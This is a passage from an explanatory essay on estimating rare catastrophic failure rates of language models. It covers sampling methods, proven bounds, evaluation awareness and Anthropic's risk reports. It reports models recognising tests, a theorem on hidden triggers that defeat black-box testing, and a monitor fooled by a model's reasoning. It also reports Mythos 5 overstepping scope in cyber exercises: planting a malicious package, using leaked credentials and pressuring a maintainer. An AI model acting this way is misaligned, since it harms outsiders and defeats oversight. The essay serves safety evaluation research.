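Wu and Hilton's other approach works without any failing inputs. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses activations, which are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. It records the last activations before the output on 65,000 ordinary inputs, then splits each record into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that matters especially for the target token. It joins every first part to every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and calculates how many would produce that token.

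Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual on one input in 10,000. Six or seven of the 65,000 inputs will have an unusual first part and about as many an unusual second part, but probably none will have both. Recombining the parts still gives an estimate of one in 100 million. As with redundant aircraft software, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the parts are independent.

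A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table compares all four methods with a baseline that always gives the same best guess, which does about as well as ordinary sampling can here. The figures are root-mean-square errors, converted from Wu and Hilton's results on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | Typical error, 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
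|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13-fold | 14-fold | 14-fold |
| Bell curve | 11-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Recombined activations | 7-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4-fold | 6-fold | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6-fold | 6-fold | 5-fold |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, and the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. When they recombined activations from many more inputs, accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so much of the error came from assuming independence.

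These figures make every method look better than it would in practice. The raw estimates were often zero, which the scoring could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens. Someone testing for a real unknown failure would have no such probabilities to fit a curve to.

#### A score that can handle zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, remove the need for this adjustment. If p is the true probability and e is the estimate, their penalty is

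∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The penalty is also rescaled so that a tenfold error counts about equally at every level of rarity. The parameter α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate is penalised about as much as a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large, and for hundredfold errors the ratio is about 26.

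The new estimator also works with activations but replaces the recombination step with multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of artificial activations drawn from a fitted distribution. It keeps those that come closest to producing the target, copies them, varies the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

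When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new estimator beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombined activations did better, because that method tends to overestimate. Someone certifying a system against catastrophe would also prefer an overestimate. But this tendency was seen only in a few small models, and the method can still underestimate.

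The rarest results are also uncertain because a token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the "true" value then has a standard error of about 48%.

### Rare outputs from one prompt

When the prompt is fixed and only the model's response is random, a tester can apply importance sampling to the responses. Angell and colleagues used this method to measure the elicitation probabilities in their study of reworded requests. They adjusted a model's activations to create a less safe version that gave harmful answers more often, sampled responses from it, and used a grading model to identify the harmful ones. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. Both probabilities are easy to calculate because a language model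 assigns a probability to every token it might write next.

The less safe version has to stay close to the original because small differences multiply over a long response. If it makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. A few responses with extreme weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or use the less safe one to generate only the beginning of each response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

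On the original 313 requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

The method produces estimates much lower than one in 10,000, but the 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm them. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take hundreds of billions of responses to check directly. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates are only as accurate as the grader. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, so the results do not cover agents.

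#### Iterative unalignment

A tester needs examples of a behaviour to build a less safe version in this way, and a very rare behaviour may have none. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for examples by training a copy of the model with a separate score that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. If the behaviour is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the score could reward any attempt to delete data. The behaviour requires such an attempt, though many attempts would not count as the behaviour.

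Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the altered copy writes a batch of responses, and training raises the score while penalising departures from the original model. The penalty increases if the weights in the batch become too uneven. After training, the estimate is computed from a fresh set of the copy's samples.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in a short passage. Such events are harmless, but their rates are easy to check. At every step the model assigns the chosen token a probability, even if it writes a different one, and averaging these probabilities over many passages gives the true rate. For the rarest events, near one in a billion, this averaging was accurate to about 1%.

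The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth.

| Event | True rate | Direct sampling | Iterative unalignment, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token passage, GPT-2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 |
| One token, 10-token passage, Gemma-2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,400 |
| Three tokens in a set order, GPT-2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,200 |
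| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,100 |

For single tokens, training used another 38,400 samples per event. When all computation is counted, the saving in the first row falls from about 84,000-fold to about 950-fold, and the saving in the last row is only 11-fold. Three tokens can appear in six different orders, and the altered copy has to produce all of them often enough. A real failure such as data loss could happen in far more ways.

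### A small apparent error can hide half the risk

Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over many runs, but a single run can still be badly wrong without visible sign. Suppose a model has two types of failure, A and B, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The altered model produces A in one of every 10 samples on average, but B in only one of every 100,000.

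| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability under the altered model | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight of each failure found | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| Expected number in 1,000 samples | 100 | 0.01 |

For simplicity, all failures of the same type have the same weight. In 99 runs out of 100, the tester sees about 100 failures of type A and none of type B. The estimate is then 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or one in a million, which is half the true rate. The standard error calculated from the sample is only about 10%, so the 95% interval, roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, excludes the true rate.

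In the remaining run, a single failure of type B adds 0.1/1,000 to the estimate. This raises it to about 101 in a million, or 50 times the true rate. The estimates average two in a million over all runs, as the theory predicts, but almost no individual run gives an estimate close to that average.

Repeating the run helps little, since there is a 95% chance that five runs would all miss type B. Comparing the weights doesn't help either, because the observed failures all have the same weight. The tester needs about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing type B even once. Yang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a simulated event that their altered distribution covers on only one side. Most batches miss the other side, so the weights look far more even than they are. They warn that the observed weights cannot certify that the altered model covers every way the event can happen.

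### Sampling only from the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered. Its method, which comes from physics simulations, starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in small groups and removes some from crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number. Each response carries a weight, and the copying and removal leave each group's total weight unchanged. For example, if a group's only response has a weight of 0.01 and is replaced by ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001.

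The estimate is unbiased no matter how the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version grouped early fragments by the model's activations and later ones by a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was even less efficient. Even with the best version, the standard deviation of estimates across separate runs was larger than the rate itself.

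They also report tests on Llama 3.1 8B with harmful-answer rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. The weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference rates than those from the method of Angell and colleagues, but these failures are not rare. Direct sampling would be expected to find between three and 39 of them in the 1,024 samples used in each run.

The method's advantage was clearest when Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Under the broader definition, the reference rate was 29 in 100,000. Two methods that steer towards the original event gave estimates of 11 and 12 in 100,000 from their existing samples, because those samples contained few of the newly included stories. The weighted ensembles gave between 28 and 33. The hidden error in the example above can therefore occur in practice. A developer who certifies a model against one list of harms may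 have to recertify it when someone adds to the list.

### Proven lower bounds and missing upper bounds

For a single prompt, it is possible to prove that the failure rate is at least a certain size. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of any response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Their program searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. Different responses can't occur on the same attempt, so if the search finds harmful responses y₁, …, yₖ,

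failure rate ≥ P(y₁) + … + P(yₖ).

This bound has no sampling error, and each new harmful response found raises it. The program uses the model's activations to guide its search, and if they guide it poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid. The proof depends on the grader, since wrongly flagging a harmless response would make the bound too high. In several of the experiments, the grader was just a list of words.

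In one test, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a request for dangerous information. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the failure rate was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures, which gave a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 0.052. The true rate could therefore be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The result also depends on how much randomness the developer allows in the model's choice of words. At a much lower setting, the proven minimum was only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

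A tester could also search the same tree for harmless responses and subtract their total probability from 1 to get an upper bound on the probability of a harmful one. But there are too many harmless responses to check. GPT-2 could write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token passages. Even if a model assigns 90% probability to each token in its most likely 100-token response, that response has a probability of just 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Checking a thousand responses would therefore account for less than 3% of the total, leaving an upper bound above 97%. To prove an upper bound of one in a million, the tester would have to check responses that make up 99.9999% of the total probability.

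If a tester could show that altering a model makes *every* harmful response more likely, then samples from the altered model with no harmful responses would give a stronger upper bound on the original model's failure rate. If each harmful response became at least 1,000 times as likely, n such samples would bound the original rate at 3/(1,000n), at 95% confidence. But the tester would have to show this even for harmful responses that nobody has seen. In the example of two failure types, the alteration makes type A 100,000 times as likely but type B only ten times as likely.

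Lower bounds can still show that a system fails to meet a standard. The hypothetical assistant had a ceiling of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message. If an answer like those in the Llama test counted as the catastrophic event, and more than about one message in 16 million contained that request, the proven minimum would put the assistant over its ceiling. But a low lower bound is no evidence of safety, since the search may just have been short.

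### The case for using model internals

Importance sampling over inputs and the search for harmful responses both depend on finding examples of failure. Wu and Hilton give an example of an output whose probability is easy to estimate even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. The standard function SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen string, but anyone who understands the function can treat its output as random and estimate the chance of that string as one in 2²⁵⁶. Similarly, if a model had a trigger too well hidden for any search to find, someone who understood the model's internal workings might still be able to estimate how often the trigger would occur.

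Wu and Hilton suggest applying such an estimate to a very wide distribution of inputs, one that gives some probability to any input the model might receive in use. This would help with new inputs, but the probabilities would be extremely small. If some messages were a trillion times as likely in use as in the wide distribution, a ceiling of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ in use would require one of about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁶ in the wide distribution. No amount of sampling could reach that level, but a calculation from the model's internals could at least produce a number that small. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident.

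Estimates like this are also of interest because developers could train a model to lower them. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training to lower an estimate from activations might reduce failures that nobody has found. As with Anthropic's forecasts, though, training on the estimate could make it less reliable.

Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues that presents a method for estimating the outputs of wide neural networks without running them on any samples. The method can be more efficient than sampling, including for some rare events. But those networks have random weights and mathematically simple inputs. Training creates structure that the method could miss.

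The main objection to calculating a failure rate from a model's internals is that a useful estimate has to rely on unproven assumptions about how those internals are related. Suppose a failure requires two internal conditions, each of which holds on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, the failure rate is one in a million. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere between zero and one in 1,000. Adding a third condition of the same kind lowers the estimate under independence to one in a billion, but the proven ceiling is still one in 1,000. A large model has very many internal quantities whose relationships nobody knows, so a ceiling that allows for every possible relationship will usually be too loose to use.

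The tighter estimates all depend on assumptions that can fail. Recombining activations assumes the two parts are independent, and Wu and Hilton's extra samples showed that this assumption caused errors. Parulekar and Liu's estimator assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to that shape being wrong in the tails. The estimator can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call their results diagnostic evidence and say the method does not certify safety.

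Researchers can test such assumptions only where they already know the right probability. Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion samples to get rough reference values for probabilities of one in a billion. Equally rough values at the assistant's ceiling would take about 160 trillion samples, more than the 110 trillion clean messages that would have established the ceiling directly.

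## Models that behave differently when they are tested

However precisely a tester measures a rare failure, the measurement only describes the model's behaviour on the tester's inputs. This is rarely a problem for an engine, which will run on the road as it ran on the test bench if the bench reproduces the same fuel, load and temperature. A language model, however, responds to text, and the text of a test often shows that it is a test. It may read like an exam question, mention a company that does not exist, or ask for the answer in a file with a standard name. A model that can recognise these signs can behave differently when it is tested.

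If a model behaves differently when it is tested, its failure probability f(x), in the notation used for OpenAI's simulated deployments, can depend on whether the input x looks like a test. Test inputs usually differ from real inputs in this respect, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

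### A theorem about hidden conditions

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a limit on what a tester can learn about such a model by sending it inputs and reading its answers. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless a hidden condition holds, which happens for at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of inputs in use. The condition might be that nothing in the input suggests a test, but the theorem also covers conditions unrelated to recognising tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a driverless car that rarely met snow in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region.

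Each answer receives a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the model's risk is its average loss in use. L is the difference between the average loss when the condition holds and the average loss when it does not. If L is 1, the model always fails under the condition and never fails otherwise. A tester observes the answers to m random test inputs and estimates the risk. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error in the worst case is at least

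(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the condition holds for a tenth of inputs in use (δ = 0.1) but for only one test input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), with L = 1 and m = 100,000. Then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the average error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. That is nearly a trillion times the hypothetical assistant's ceiling of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message.

The proof compares two models, one safe and one with the hidden condition. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 100,000 test inputs meets the condition. If none does, the tester cannot use the answers to distinguish the models and has no basis for giving them different estimates. But the true risk is 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the other. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe model and wrong by 0.1 for the other, while an estimate of 0.05 is wrong by 0.05 for both. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 0.1,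 so they average at least 0.05. Multiplying this average by 0.905 gives a lower bound of 0.045. Srivastava's proof uses a cruder step that makes the published bound weaker than necessary by a factor of two.

In this example the condition is 100,000 times as common in use as in the test, and this ratio is the multiplier M from the discussion of simulated deployments. After 100,000 clean trials, the bound M × 3/n is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The tester would need about 3 million test inputs for a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once. Someone who knew ε could plan for that, but nobody knows ε for an undiscovered condition.

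Srivastava also considers testers who choose their own inputs. If the condition is scattered at random over all possible inputs, choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help, and the average error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This figure is much smaller because such a condition is typically as rare in use as in the test. If the condition works like a cryptographic lock, someone with the key could make the model fail on every input in use, and no tester without the key could feasibly distinguish the model from a safe one. This result depends on standard but unproven assumptions.

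Srivastava constructed the unsafe models for the proofs, and writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions. The main theorem assumes that the unsafe model gives no sign of its fault when the condition is absent, but a real model might well give some. For evaluation awareness to cause this problem in practice, models must be able to distinguish tests from real use and must behave differently as a result. The evidence that models can make this distinction is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their behaviour.

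### How well models recognise tests

As part of their work on simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They showed a separate copy of the model complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used monitoring models to read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked. One monitor looked for statements that GPT-5.2 might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people oversee and grade the model.

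| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
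| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

On every traditional test, including two not in the table, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

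Suppose a model misbehaved only when it classified its situation as real, and did so as accurately as the detector. The detector misclassified about one in 10,000 of the scheming tests as real use. The model would therefore have about a 37% chance of passing all of 10,000 such tests, yet it could misbehave on nearly 95% of real messages.

The same reasoning gives a correction to the zero-failure bound. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other trials show how it behaves when it notices nothing. The bound for that behaviour is approximately

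3/((1 − a)n).

If *a* is 99%, 1,000 clean trials count as only ten, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 26%. If *a* is 5.12%, as in the simulated deployment, about 949 trials count and the bound is 0.32%. The correction also assumes that the trials the model failed to recognise otherwise resemble real use.

However, these figures for *a* come from a detector that had the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests. It may have recognised others without saying so, or it may not have considered whether they were tests. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model acts on it. When GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test, Williams and colleagues' graders more often judged that this had affected its decisions if it was in an alignment test than if it was in a simulated deployment,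 but they were judging the model's stated reasons. To find out whether signs of a test change the model's actions, an experiment would have to vary only those signs and keep the task the same.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real targets

The closest thing to such an experiment happened by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find hidden data on a practice network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

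In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic had taken such statements as evidence of what its models believed, but by September it thought this had been a mistake. When its researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% of them that way.

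The researchers then edited the transcript and let the model continue from two points. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, they added evidence that the setting was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Evidence that the setting was *simulated* did not significantly change its actions either.

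A blunter message worked better. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was a live host on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An explicit reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

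A second investigation concerned a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

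UK AISI's researchers replayed this case in October (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from a summary of the work so far, like those models use to continue long tasks. They inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or asserting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. Another model simulated the results of every action, so nobody was harmed.

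After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

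One unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 statements did not stop it in UK AISI's. The incidents and the wording were different, and Anthropic's line appeared in the output immediately before the model's next action, not in a long summary. Anthropic's finding that scope reminders lose their effect within a few turns suggests that position matters, but nobody has tested this explanation across the two cases.

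### What the incidents imply about tests

For Mythos 5 in this kind of exercise, behaviour in a simulation seems to be a broadly fair guide to behaviour outside one, because the model attacked in the replays whether or not the evidence suggested that its target was real. But the researchers began the replays partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing a course it had already chosen. They also ran the replays in simulated surroundings, so a model that saw through all the edits would have behaved in the same way as one that was indifferent to them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often.

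Srivastava's theorem concerns a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. In these incidents, Mythos 5 instead behaved badly in a test, which turned out to include real people. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. The audits gave false reassurance because they left out this kind of input, and that explanation does not require the model to have hidden anything.

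Evaluation awareness can make a test overstate or understate the danger. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour when the model has said that nothing was real, because models also call their surroundings simulated when they are not. Even GPT-5.2's detector labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic as tests. At that rate, the hypothetical assistant would mistake about 54 million real messages a day for tests.

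When a model may recognise a test, a failure should carry more weight than a clean result. Suppose an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time when it does not recognise it, while a safe model fails 1% of the time. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 0.10, and a failure multiplies them by 90. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves well each time it does, so that it fails only 9% of the time overall. A clean result now multiplies the odds by 0.92, which is almost no evidence, while a failure still multiplies them by 9.

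The incidents also cast doubt on two easier ways of gathering evidence. One is to ask a model what it would do, or whether an action is harmful, and count its answers as trials. Mythos 5 often answered correctly and then attacked. The other is to have a monitoring model grade records of real use. Anthropic tested such a monitor on the PyPI incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The absence of flags from such a monitor would therefore be weak evidence that a model had behaved safely.

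### Better results from newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were far lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These models also showed much more awareness that the scenarios might be alignment tests than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

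If Mythos 5.1 were harmless whenever it recognised a test and otherwise as dangerous as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 99.5% of the scenarios for test awareness to explain the whole improvement. The OpenAI detector reached that level on most traditional tests when asked, so this is conceivable, but it is an extreme assumption. A mixture of real improvement and awareness seems more likely. UK AISI likewise cannot rule out that awareness affects behaviour in its tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

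A clean result can also be misleading if the model stopped because the task was too hard. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles. It might have gone further in an easier scenario, or with more skill.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Anthropic ran its own simulated version of the exercise 150 times and found at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Newer models did better in both tests, but the rate for Mythos 5.1 is about 100 times as high in Anthropic's test as in UK AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used scenarios created by an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do such things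 in use.

The awareness problem also cannot be removed from Anthropic's figures. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. If Mythos 5.1 had thought the targets were real, it might have refused, or it might have found an excuse, as Mythos 5 did.

### What realistic inputs can repair

Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs that let a model recognise a traditional test, as the detection rates for GPT-5.2 show. When checking for common faults in ordinary chats, a developer who uses such inputs has much less reason to worry that the model is behaving better because it is being tested.

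This works less well for catastrophes, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to cause one. A tester who wants to know what a model would do with access to a power station's controls has to invent the situation, and models recognise invented situations. Anthropic describes how hard it is to make them convincing, because a language model writes the messages from supposed human colleagues and they can read that way. The problem also seems to be growing. In 24% of UK AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%.

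Old conversations rarely exercise a new model's new abilities. Their realism also does not protect against behaviour triggered by a hidden condition unrelated to testing. If a model's behaviour changed after a certain date or news event, conversations recorded earlier would not reveal the change, however natural they looked.

Matching detection rates are also a coarse measure of similarity. The simulated and real rates in the table differ by 0.26 percentage points, so the two distributions of transcripts differ by at least that much in total variation distance. This difference is unimportant when estimating how often a model invents facts, but it is about 100 billion times too large for a bound on catastrophes, unless the developer can show that the model does not behave worse where the distributions differ.

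The only way to remove every sign of simulation is to test on real systems, where a failure can do real harm. UK AISI came close to this in July because it had deliberately given the models internet access, then its standard practice in cybersecurity tests. It no longer does so.

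## Anthropic's risk reports, which rate the risk in words

Someone has to decide whether a model is safe to use, even if testing leaves doubts. Anthropic combines many kinds of evidence about its most capable models and rates the risk of catastrophe in words, such as "very low".

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required a written case about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out that a model had reached this level was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised a report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached that level. On its policy page, Anthropic says that the later company-wide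 reports "quantify risk", but they still rate it in words.

### The ratings and the reasons for changing them

| Date | Models | Rating of the risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
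| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, as practice for future obligations under the policy. The work took six months and involved hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 kept the same rating, partly because that model was similar to its predecessor in training and ability.

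Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) contains some findings that suggest lower risk from Mythos Preview and others that suggest higher risk. The model seemed to be the best aligned that Anthropic had released, and the company had improved its monitoring. But the model was much more capable, especially at getting around restrictions, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors were dangerous at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

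The safety document for Mythos 5 originally rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Numerical ratings could have differed by mistake too, but readers would have known by how much.

In August, Anthropic rated the same model "low", this time deliberately. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's arguments led to "very low" but it chose "low" out of caution. Anthropic gave the same reason when it rated Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying it had become less certain after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

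The news site Axios reported the change under the headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Stating the risk in numbers would distinguish rising risk from rising doubt. Suppose Anthropic had earlier been 99% confident that the chance of catastrophe was at most one in 10,000. It could express more doubt by lowering the 99%, or more danger by raising the one in 10,000. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean either. The change is still reasonable, because an assessor who trusts the evidence less should usually assign catastrophe a higher probability.

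### Which harms the ratings cover

Anthropic rates the risk of an action that makes a later disaster more likely, not the risk of the disaster itself. For example, a model might distort the results of safety research and lead people to trust a dangerous successor. A footnote to the Mythos Preview report gives an example of the scale Anthropic has in mind, an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This figure describes how severe the action would be, not how probable it is.

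The definition of the risk also changed between reports. In February, Anthropic considered actions that contribute to "catastrophic" outcomes, including innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it considered "significantly harmful" outcomes and excluded honest mistakes. The first change widens the definition and the second narrows it, so it is unclear how comparable the risks are when Anthropic describes one as "higher than for previous models".

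The August assessment covers eight pathways to harm:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
- poisoning the training data of later models
- escaping to outside computers
- running unauthorised copies inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments.

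For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used only the first six, because few outsiders had access to the model. thezvi objects that clearing a list of expected dangers gives little assurance about unexpected ones, particularly if the company designed its safeguards with that list in mind. To address this gap, Anthropic separately claims that its list is sufficient. That claim depends on people having thought of the right dangers, which no test of the model can confirm.

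### The structure of the argument

The February report on Opus 4.6 distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with *coherent* misaligned goals would pursue them across many situations and try to hide them. A model with *context-dependent* misalignment would act on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations and would not hide it elsewhere.

Anthropic makes three claims against coherent misalignment: its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce coherent misaligned goals, its tests found no evidence of them, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone. It also claims that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason without leaving visible traces would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the company's safeguards. Anthropic admits that its case against context-dependent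 misalignment is weaker and depends more on which scenarios it tests.

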